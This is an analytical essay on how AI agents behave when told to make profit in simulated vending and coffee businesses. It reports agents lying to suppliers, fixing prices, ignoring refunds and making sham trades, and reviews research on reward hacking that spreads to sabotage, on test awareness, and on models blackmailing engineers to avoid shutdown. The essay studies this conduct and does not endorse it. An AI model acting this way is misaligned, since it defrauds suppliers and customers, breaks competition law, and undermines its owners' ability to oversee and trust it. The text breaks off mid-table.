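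Opus 5 also did many things that had no such benefit. It proposed or joined a cartel in every game, and tried to divide the market so that each agent would sell different products. It began selling stock wholesale, offered its rivals discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its job was to manage one. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

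Opus 5 was more careful with customers but treated them hardly better. It never lied to them directly, but it ignored requests for refunds they were owed and paid out $8.54 in all six games combined. An evaluator who counted only false statements would have missed this.

Despite all this, Opus 5 did not finish first. TechFeed reported that Sol ended with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* claims that Opus 5 earned its $11,182 only by repeatedly lying and breaking deals. But that was its solo balance, so broken deals can't have contributed to it, though invented quotes and ignored refunds may have.

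### Lies without cartels

Two months later, Andon Labs tested Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and none of them colluded in the four Arena games they played together. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

That is a large change from Opus 5. If both models had been equally likely to collude in any given game, all six games with collusion would have been Opus 5's by chance only about one time in 210. But collusion takes at least two participants, and the models faced different competitors. Opus 5 played against Sol, which proposed a price floor itself. Opus 5.5 might have found it harder to refuse a good offer from Sol.

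All three of the September models still lied to suppliers. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by roughly 0.79 and sent the results to a new supplier as its previous distributor's prices. A can of Coca-Cola that had cost about $1.20 was listed at 95 cents. The model also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. In the run where it told a supplier it was paying $1.00 for sodas, that price was a discount it had requested from its existing supplier but had not received.

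Grok 4.7 used a similar method. It asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 for a product to match a price of $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45. It also lied to its rivals and refused most refunds. When a supplier sent the same shipment twice by mistake, Grok kept quiet and wrote this into its notes as a policy. Such a note can do more damage than a single lie because the agent will read it again long after it has forgotten the original reason.

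GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs had previously cited OpenAI's models as an example of high scores without misconduct. That description fits GPT-5.5, whose quoted prices matched its real ones, and GPT-6 Astra, which never lied. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, given the incident involving the $2.15 bottles.

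There is less evidence on the newest models. 新智元 reported Gemini 4 Carbon's record balance in November but did not describe how the model had treated its suppliers and customers. 新智元's account of Fable 5.2 concerns suspicion and excessive caution, not fraud.

### Does misconduct pay?

Press coverage has often treated the misconduct as the reason for the money. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, for example, claims that Opus 4.6 "boosted profits by bending rules to the breaking point". Setting conduct beside earnings gives a less tidy result:

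| Model | Average balance alone | Lies to suppliers or customers | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None found | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None found |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | None reported | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None found |
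| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None found | None reported |

The six models that lied to suppliers or customers averaged $10,723 and the other three averaged $10,886, but adding or removing one model can change which group has the higher average. Opus 4.8 also belongs in the second group, and adding it would lower that group's average to about $10,000 at most, since its balance was too low for the top ten on Andon Labs' September leaderboard. Removing Astra instead would lower the average to less than $8,600.

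Closer comparisons give mixed results. Astra was honest and beat GPT-6 Sol, a dishonest model from the same company and month. Opus 4.7 was dishonest and beat Opus 4.8. In both pairs, the models also differed in general ability, and Opus 4.8 was unusually easy to cheat.

The table shows that an agent can reach the top of this benchmark without lying, but not whether Opus 5.5 would have made less money if it had told the truth. The individual cases suggest that it would have, at least sometimes, because a supplier matched its false price of $1.00. That saved 35 cents per soda, which would come to $350 over a thousand sodas.

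A better test would vary only the lie. An evaluator could save the simulation at day 200, just before Opus 5.5 sent its false price list, and restart it twice, once with the supplier receiving the invented prices and once with the real ones. Repeating this for a few dozen lies would show how much a lie earns on average, without comparing models that differ in many other ways. It would still only measure how simulated suppliers respond, and a real wholesaler might already know what its competitors charge.

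### Did the prompt ask for it?

One common objection is that these agents did what they were told. Futurism's headline described them as maximising profits "at all costs", and critics often cite an instruction to do "whatever it takes". The main goal in Andon Labs' published prompt, to maximise profits and the bank balance, is milder.

*Andon Labs*, a set of secondhand notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Arena prompt that added pressure by threatening less profitable agents with shutdown. That threat gives an agent a reason to cheat that an ordinary shop manager doesn't have, so its conduct is weaker evidence of how agents would behave if simply told to maximise profit.

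Anthropic has partly blamed the prompt. In its system card for Opus 4.6, it noted that the model was more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive others in a test that explicitly told it to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. But that comparison also supports the usual reply, that the prompt isn't the whole explanation because earlier models behaved better under the same pressure. Andon Labs says in its slides for AI Engineer that it aims to create incentives without forcing a model into any particular behaviour. Astra didn't lie, although it had the same incentive to raise its balance as GPT-6 Sol.

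So the prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, although it may still be a necessary part of the explanation. The same models might all behave well if the prompt also told them to keep their promises and obey the law. That would reassure owners who remember to include such an instruction, but less so those who simply ask for a profit, as the founders of Andon Market did with Luna, and assume the agent knows not to commit fraud. Job descriptions for human managers rarely include a rule against defrauding suppliers.

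Another version of the objection is that the owner of a business should decide how ethical its agent is. On this view, a useful assistant offers every option, including dishonest ones, and can play a corrupt shopkeeper when asked. This has some merit if the agent presents the options and waits. But in Vending-Bench the agent chooses the dishonest option and carries it out, and the supplier never agreed to let the owner set the rules. In a real business, the owner might also be held responsible for a price-fixing scheme she didn't know about.

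### Knowing that nobody is real

The models in the July games knew that they were in a simulation, which Andon Labs' researchers accept as a limitation. Robbing a bank in a video game doesn't show that a person is willing to rob a real one. Similarly, if Opus 5 believed that its customers were simulated, the fact that it ignored their refund requests may be weak evidence of how it would treat a business's real customers.

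Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replied that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has yet shown that current models do. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that models confuse the two.

The pattern of the agents' refusals provides some better evidence. Fable 5 formed cartels but refused to commit insurance fraud. Opus 5 ignored refund requests but avoided lying directly to customers, and Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times while inventing prices for its suppliers. If these models had considered only that nobody could get hurt, they would have had no reason to hold back in any of these cases. They seem to have applied some standards inside the simulation, but inconsistently. That fits Andon Labs' view that models justify bad behaviour to themselves, since some acts are easier to excuse than others.

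Knowing about a test can also improve a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an environment built to tempt models into taking a dishonest shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

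This may still be consistent with the idea that models cheat because they think nothing is real. A model that learns it is in a test can conclude that nobody will be harmed, which makes cheating easier to excuse, but it can also conclude that somebody is watching how it behaves. The line in peralice's prompt strongly suggested the second. Telling the model only that all the suppliers were software might have had the opposite effect, which would be easy to test.

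Anthropic's own audits suggest that evaluation awareness is a growing problem. The company examined the internal workings of its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to system card figures collected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did.

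Opus 5.5 may have turned down cartels partly because it suspected it was being graded, and this is the most important question about the vending results. The rise in such awareness from 32% to 36% seems too small to explain the change from collusion in all six games to none, but those percentages come from other tasks, and awareness could be much higher in a year-long vending simulation.

Trials in real businesses provide a partial check. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent false invoices to real strangers, whether or not the agents believed they were real. But those trials weren't designed to measure dishonesty and can't be repeated exactly. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, Andon Labs has tried to combine the advantages of real trials and simulations by making digital clones, which are copies of a real deployment that continue as simulations.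 An agent in a clone of Luna's shop would start with a history of real emails and sales, so it should have fewer clues that the next customer is software.

### Bluffing and ordinary business

Another reply is that people in business do these things every day. Buyers exaggerate their other offers, and few shops seek out customers who are owed refunds. Poker players bluff, and people generally don't think worse of them for it.

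Poker players agree to a game that allows bluffing. Haggling is similar, because both sides expect a buyer who says "I can't go above a dollar" to find another ten cents. Andon Labs accepts this and doesn't count asking for a low price as misconduct. Making up a list of past prices is different, because the seller may reasonably take it as fact. Vending-Bench complicates the comparison by including suppliers that cheat. A model that has already lost money to a bait-and-switch may start to treat every negotiation as having no rules, as some human buyers would.

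The other conduct is harder to defend as bluffing. A shop that promises a refund and keeps the money has broken its word to a customer who wasn't playing a game. Price-fixing between competitors is a crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison, and Opus 5 had enough legal knowledge to identify the risk.

Whether the models behave unusually is a separate question. If people given the same prompt invented as many quotes in the Arena as Grok did, the results would be better evidence about the game than about language models. Even then, an owner might want an agent that behaves better than an average competitor with $500 and nothing to lose.

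### Anthropic's own measurements

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it claimed that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed reports that the account of Opus 5 forming cartels and inventing quotes appeared five days later, and presents that account as directly contradicting Anthropic's claim.

They may both be right. A developer's audit usually covers a wide range of situations, and a rate averaged over all of them can hide bad conduct in one. Suppose a model deceives people in 2% of 1,000 audit conversations, of which ten involve running a business for profit. If its next version halves the rate in the other 990 but deceives people in all ten business conversations, the overall rate would still be about 2%, even though the vending results would be much worse.

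The two tests also run for different lengths of time. An Arena agent sends thousands of messages over a simulated year, and one invented quote is enough to put the run on Andon Labs' list. The vending results are therefore more relevant to an owner hiring an agent to negotiate with suppliers, while the broader audit is more relevant to someone who wants help with a tax return.

Neither test is precise enough to rank models closely. Andon Labs' researchers say Vending-Bench is more a source of individual observations than a sound basis for comparing how trustworthy different models are. They also choose which examples to publish, as they do with the real shops.

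### Prices that rise without an agreement

Andon Labs found most of the cartels because the agents discussed them by email. Experiments suggest that pricing algorithms can raise prices without such discussion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used programs much simpler than a language model. Two of them repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each kept a table with an estimate, Q, of how much profit it could expect over time from charging a given price after the prices both had charged in the previous round. After every round it updated the relevant entry:

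new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q next round).

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. For example, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, if the old estimate is 100, the round's profit is 6 and the best estimate for the next round is 100, the new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 100) = 100.15. The programs tried many prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the ones with the highest estimates. Profit was their only reward, and they were not programmed to cooperate.

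To measure the outcome, the four economists compared the programs' profit with two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers do as well as a single monopolist would. Across a wide range of settings, it was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. If two lemonade shops would each make $500 a month under competition and $600 as a perfect cartel, each would make $580 at Δ = 0.8.

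High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both prices gradually returned to their original level over the next several rounds. The forced cut usually cost the first program more than it gained. The same logic applies to the price war over bottled water, where the threat of a drop to $1.60 would have made Sol's one-cent trick a mistake. The programs had learned by trial and error to retaliate against price cuts, without sending each other messages.

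The programs were slow to learn to collude. In a typical setting, their behaviour took around 850,000 rounds to stabilise, which would be more than 2,300 years of daily price changes. A company could train them in a simulation first, but they would then have to cope with rivals and customers they hadn't practised on. Collusion weakened with more sellers, although it didn't disappear when there were four.

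Agents based on language models can learn to keep prices high much faster than earlier pricing algorithms, because the models' training already covers price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and was shown past prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written for itself. Prices settled well above the competitive level, although the agents could not communicate and nothing in their instructions suggested that they cooperate.

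The experiment is also relevant to the argument about Andon Labs' prompt, because Fish and colleagues varied the wording. One version told agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged bolder experiments and reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher ones, and the agents using it wrote more often about wanting to avoid a price war. A shop owner would not see either version as an invitation to break the law. So the wording matters a good deal, but an owner could get cartel prices without writing anything like "whatever it takes".

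Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted the software from changes in how they set prices. Among stations with only one or two nearby competitors, profit margins rose only where all of them appeared to have adopted it. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station should have gained from it even when its competitors hadn't adopted it.

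This kind of pricing is hard to address legally. American competition law generally requires an agreement, and two sellers may not have made one if each keeps its prices high because it expects the other to do the same. The agents in the July Arena games would be much easier to prosecute because they put their proposals in writing and one of them cited the statute.

Andon Labs found no collusion in the September games, and Opus 5.5's roughly thirty refusals to join cartels are a real improvement. But an agent can refuse to join any cartel and still learn that its rivals will keep their water at $2.15 as long as it does the same. To detect this, an evaluator would have to compare the agents' prices with what the same agents charge when they can't see each other's prices.

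## What models learn when sales or profit is the training reward

The pricing programs that learned to punish price cuts were trained with profit as their only reward, whereas the language models in Vending-Bench were only instructed to make money. A model can apply what it learns from a reward to products and customers it has never seen.

Two detailed experiments from 2025 trained language models on commercial results. Both rewarded a single sales message, not a year of trading.

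### From a buyer's choice to a change in the weights

When a model is trained on sales messages, it writes several for the same product, real or simulated buyers respond, and a training algorithm makes the successful messages more likely.

Suppose a lemonade shop's model writes two posters at a time and learns from whichever one customers prefer. Nobody asks it to lie, but 2% of its posters happen to include a false claim, such as that the drink prevents colds. When a false poster competes with a true one, the false one wins 60% of the time. The share of winning posters that are false is then

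0.02² + 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.6 ≈ 0.024.

The first term covers pairs in which both posters are false, and the second covers pairs in which only one is false and the false one wins. If the model learns to write exactly like the winners, its rate of false claims rises from 2% to 2.4%. After ten rounds, the rate would be about 11%.

If customers could spot the false claims and chose the true poster 60% of the time, one round would cut the rate to 1.6%. The same reward can therefore teach a model to be more or less honest, depending on what customers can check.

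### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran one round of this process with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote one-paragraph sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, with 1,024 products for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou prompted them to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

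OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, each with a short biography. One was Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz. Each customer read two pitches, commented on them and chose one to buy.

El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. Training then reduces

L = −log π(m | a),

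averaged over all the products, where π(m | a) is the probability that the model writes the winning pitch m when given product a. A lower L means that the model is more likely to write the winner.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what all 20 customers thought of the two pitches. This is another way to address the credit assignment problem, because a comment can show which part of the winning pitch worked, while a sale shows only which pitch won.

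El and Zou measured the gain in sales by having each trained model compete against its untrained version. They then used GPT-4o, a larger model, to check the pitches for misrepresentation.

| Model and training method | Share of sales won against untrained version | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
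| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. Rejection fine-tuning raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. The largest relative rise in deceptive marketing, 57%, was in a Qwen model whose sales barely increased. These results don't show a consistent tradeoff between honesty and sales.

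Every customer in the experiment had to buy one of the two products, so the trained model could increase its sales only by winning a larger share of a fixed number of purchases. The experiment doesn't show whether better pitches would persuade more people to buy.

### Three more pitches in a thousand

Llama's 14% rise is about three extra flagged pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o flagged an average of 23.3 pitches from the untrained model and 26.7 from the version trained with text feedback. El and Zou ran the check three times, with 18, 26 and 26 pitches flagged for the untrained model and 28, 26 and 26 for the trained one, so nearly all of the difference comes from a single check. An 80% chance of detecting a rise this small would require roughly 36,000 pitches from each model.

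The evidence is stronger when the results are combined. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and type of customer, from an average of 1.7% before training to 2.1% after. Several combinations share the same untrained model, so the eight results are not independent, but a small real increase is still the most likely explanation.

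The check has weaknesses. It used GPT-4o to judge whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an odd way to test whether a product claim is true. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sales pitches and missed two misleading ones. It flagged none of the ten honest pitches, but ten is too few to rule out a low false-alarm rate. A rate of 1% would account for ten of the 23 flags on the untrained Llama model.

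Most of the sales gain must have come from something other than the flagged claims. Even if every flagged pitch from the model trained with text feedback had won all its comparisons instead of half, that would account for only 2.60% × 0.5 = 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points the model gained.

Some of the remaining examples may be ambiguous. For a Garmin watch case, the untrained model did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning it advertised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it said the case was silicone. That may be true, but the product description did not mention silicone, so the model had no way to verify it.

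El and Zou found larger effects in two other tasks, writing campaign speeches and writing social media posts about news articles. The share of Qwen's posts with numbers that weren't in the article rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after training with text feedback. Choosing the better of two posts can at most double the share of invented numbers among the winners, to 3.4%, so Qwen probably learned a broader style that led it to invent more. Llama's posts also became more popular after training, but the share with invented numbers fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

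### Customers who never open the box

The simulated customers never received what they bought, so they couldn't return a watch case that turned out to be plastic, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more about a product and punish invented claims, which could reduce the problem. Their result is therefore a better guide to selling products that buyers can't easily judge after purchase, such as vitamin pills, than products they can, such as canned drinks.

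GPT-4o mini may also have preferred pitches that resembled its own writing. To check this, El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The 38 people who passed the attention checks preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the model learned something that appeals to people. But nobody spent any money, and the test didn't measure whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

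El and Zou argue that simulated customers will become more realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping. A seller could then train its model against the same kind of software that makes the purchases. A shopping assistant that compared each pitch with the manufacturer's description before buying could also be harder to fool than GPT-4o mini was here.

This kind of training takes little compute. Each run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election data but allowed the sales training. The resulting model won 58.1% of sales against its untrained version.

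### Meta's advertisements

Meta's advertising system suggests variations on ads that businesses have written. Meta used the behaviour of real customers to train a model called AdLlama to suggest versions that more people would click on (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

They began with old ads for which a business had tried several texts with the same picture and the same target audience. From each pair of texts, a second model, called a reward model, learned to give a higher score to the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. In the standard formula for this kind of training, the probability that text A beats text B is

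1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. A text that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning.

AdLlama then wrote new ads, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to maximise

r − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the ad).

The drift penalty discourages strange texts that the reward model might overrate. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long ads. This was a mild case of Goodhart's law, and they could correct it because length is easy to measure. A misleading claim that attracted clicks would be much harder to notice.

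From February to April 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received suggestions either from AdLlama or from a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more ad variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, but about the same number of ads.

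Jiang and colleagues did not report whether people bought more or whether the ads were accurate. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. Suppose an ad gets 100,000 views, 3.1% of them lead to a click, and 5% of the people who click go on to buy. That makes 3,100 clicks and 155 purchases. Chance would typically shift clicks by about 2% and purchases by about 8%, so a 6.7% improvement would stand out in the clicks but not in the purchases.

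More clicks do not always mean more sales. If the new text raises clicks to 3,300 but only 4.7% of them lead to a sale, the business still makes 155 sales. At 50 cents a click, it spends another $100 without selling any more. The researchers, who are current or former Meta employees, call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they would need sales and cost figures to show that.

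Advertisers had some control over AdLlama's ads because they had to select each variation before it could run. El and Zou's models had no such check. A lemonade shop owner, for example, can reject an ad that claims her drink prevents colds because she knows it doesn't. But a busy or unscrupulous owner might approve it, and the AdLlama study doesn't measure how often advertisers approved false claims.

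### Training on a whole business

To teach a model when to restock or whether to keep a promise to a supplier, a developer would need many complete runs of a business, almost certainly in simulation. A model can't learn these decisions from a reward for a single message.

Much of what a profit reward can teach an agent depends on how the simulation is designed. The code for *EcoGym* is public, and its vending task allows up to four actions on each of 365 days. OPPO's team used EcoGym to compare models, but a developer could use the final net worth as a training reward. The agent looks for products, orders stock and sets prices, but doesn't have to bargain with suppliers by email, so it could become a better shopkeeper without any practice at lying. An agent trained on Vending-Bench 2 could learn to lie, because inventing a rival's price can get it a discount.

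Among large developers, Meta has disclosed training on clicks, but only for a small model that does one task. The closest known disclosure about a flagship model concerns business training that Anthropic dropped for Opus 4.8, and the public accounts don't say that profit was the reward. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* concludes that removing that training produced a more trustworthy model, and raises the question of which other training subjects might make models less honest.

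Opus 4.8 was also worse than Opus 4.7 at running a shop. Andon Labs found that it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. In one run, it paid a fraudulent supplier more than $9,000 for a "membership". It often left its vending machine mostly empty and refused to cut prices even after sales had stopped.

The comparison is too messy to show that business skill and dishonesty go together. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 generated about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things. Many other parts of the training may have changed too. GPT-6 Astra's results also suggest that a model can have the skill without the dishonesty.

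### Skill, habit or a lasting aim

A profit reward could improve a model's business skills, so that it sets better prices when someone asks it to run a shop. It could create a habit of deceiving people whenever that helps with the task. Or it could give the model a lasting aim of acquiring money, which it would pursue even when its user wanted something else.

The training score can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose every training prompt tells the model to earn as much as it can. A model that is good at following instructions and a model that wants money for its own sake have the same reason to find a cheap supplier. They would behave differently only when the instructions changed, so an evaluator would have to test them on tasks outside the training:

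| Task after training | Better skill only | Habit of deception | Lasting aim of acquiring money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggle with a supplier who can't check a lie | Bargains honestly | Invents a rival quote | Invents a quote if the risk seems low |
| Book a meeting room that is easier to get with a false excuse | Tells the truth | Gives the excuse | Has no special reason to lie |
| Tidy files that include the password to a company's bank account | Tidies the files | Tidies the files | Looks for a way to use the account |
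| Close a profitable shop because its owner wants to retire | Closes it | Closes it, but may lie to customers | Delays or tries to keep the money |

The evaluator should give the model the same tasks before its business training, since it may already have had the habit. Testing a copy trained for just as long on something else, such as programming, would show whether the profit reward caused the habit or any extra training would have.

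A model might also recognise the tests. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that, according to the UK AI Security Institute, Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from artificial copies 79% of the time. An agent that wanted money would have good reason to leave the bank account alone if it suspected a test. Good behaviour on these tasks would therefore be weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

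By these standards, Meta's study shows improved skill at attracting clicks but did not test for deception. El and Zou found improved skill and weak evidence of a habit of deception, but they tested each model only on the kind of writing it was trained to produce. Neither study tested for a lasting aim.

Training models to write single sales pitches also gave them little reason to become greedy, because they never held the money they earned and had no next day on which to spend it. In a year-long business, an agent that builds up cash early can buy in bulk and survive a bad month, so training would reward accumulating money as a step towards almost any later success. This might produce only good financial planning. But finding no greed in a model trained to write ads would be weak evidence that a model trained to run companies would have none.

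### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

Evidence from other kinds of training suggests that bad behavior a model learns in one area may spread to others. As El and Zou note, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples, and the models then became harmful or deceptive on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, the examples were computer programs with hidden security flaws. Those models learned by imitating examples, not from a reward.

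In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that did use rewards. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, such as by making a program exit early so that it appeared to pass. They then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used in its own training, choosing ones where such tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for AI safety research, although it had not been rewarded for any of these.

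When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but much of this spread to other misbehavior disappeared. This is probably because permission made cheating a way of following instructions, so the model was less likely to learn to act as a cheat in other situations.

It isn't clear how far this applies to profit. An agent that haggles 20 cents off the price of a can has done nothing wrong, unlike one that cheats by making a program exit early. Most of what earns money is honest, so a profit reward would usually reinforce many good decisions for every bad one. In El and Zou's sales experiment, fewer than 3% of the pitches were flagged for misrepresentation.

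The risk is probably greater when a model identifies the profitable action as wrong. In one run described by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". If training rewarded such a proposal, it would reinforce both fixing prices and making excuses for it.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model in the same simulated business. Refusing refunds would raise profit for the first copy, while the second copy's customers would always find out about the refusals and stop buying. If only the first copy then began sabotaging code, that would be strong evidence that dishonesty learned through training on profit can spread to other tasks.

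### Did training cause the vending misconduct?

Andon Labs suspects that rewards in training also explain why models lied and formed cartels in its tests. Claude World quotes the company's earlier warning about the shift from training models as helpful assistants to training them through reinforcement learning to achieve goals. But Andon Labs doesn't train these models, so it is inferring the cause from their behavior.

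The timing gives the theory some support. According to Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other earlier models often refused to collude for ethical reasons. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one note, "Ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion." The later models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 formed cartels.

Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided the misconduct that was easiest to detect rather than the most harmful. Training could produce this pattern if it punished only the misconduct that a grader noticed. The model could also have learned it from human writing, in which people often treat a bluff about a rival's price as normal business and insurance fraud as a crime.

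Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* supports this second kind of explanation for a different problem. In fictional tests, some Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic now thinks the main explanation is that the behaviour came from the initial training on text and later training failed to remove it, rather than that later training accidentally rewarded it. At the time, almost all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When Anthropic repeated a smaller version of that training on a smaller model, the misconduct fell only slightly.

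The vending misconduct could have the same origin. A model may have read thousands of stories about ruthless traders but learned to behave well only as a chat assistant. That good behavior may not carry over when the model runs a shop with an email account.

But the timing doesn't fit that account well. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 came later, so business conduct got worse after blackmail had disappeared. Newer models may have been better at spotting profitable tricks that were already in their training text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were also very capable and Andon Labs found no lies in their runs.

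The business training that Anthropic dropped is the best evidence for Andon Labs' theory, because Anthropic itself linked that training to dishonesty and the next model, Opus 4.8, lied less. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though. Fable 5, which Andon Labs reported on twelve days later, went back to lying, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether its training included the same component.

Anthropic could settle much of this by running the same vending simulation on copies of a model saved at different stages of training, which it may already have. If early copies lied as soon as they were competent enough to run the shop, the likely source would be the text the model was first trained on. If lying rose sharply during the business training, but not in a copy that skipped it, the reward would be the better explanation.

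## Ways to constrain or correct a profit objective

An owner who wants an agent to make money also has to decide what else to tell it, measure or reward. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare this with a problem from economics and law, writing an employment contract. Ideally, the contract would set a worker's pay for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one like that, because some situations are impossible to foresee, some terms cost more to write than they are worth, and courts could not check whether others were met. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI have gaps for much the same reasons.

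Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job. A robot rewarded only for each box it moves would knock the vase over.

Economists sometimes recommend "selling the firm to the agent", so that the person making the decisions keeps all the returns. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI. A social network could reward its photo-tagging system partly for advertising revenue, staff retention and good publicity, since an offensive tag would hurt all of them. This favors profit over narrower targets such as clicks, but profit only accounts for effects on the firm itself. An agent that owned the lemonade shop would have a reason to keep its regular customers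 happy but not to pay the waste collector.

### Rules in the instructions

The simplest remedy is to add the missing terms to the agent's instructions. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated coffee trade where language models run six firms. In one 30-day experiment, the two coffee roasters were told to reach $20,000 in revenue or lose their jobs. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other their 30-kilogram stocks at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 of revenue without finding a new customer.

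When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival roaster, it refused such swaps in all three runs, although it had the same target and its instructions left the method up to the agent. It filled the gap in its instructions much as the worker does with the vase. When Astra ran both roasters, they made a sham trade in every run. Astra had told no lies on Vending-Bench 2, so an agent that behaves well under one profit instruction may not behave well under a revenue target with a threat attached.

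Sugiura and colleagues then added a single sentence to the prompt for the two Astra agents:

| Instruction | Runs with sham trades | Average revenue | Average net income |
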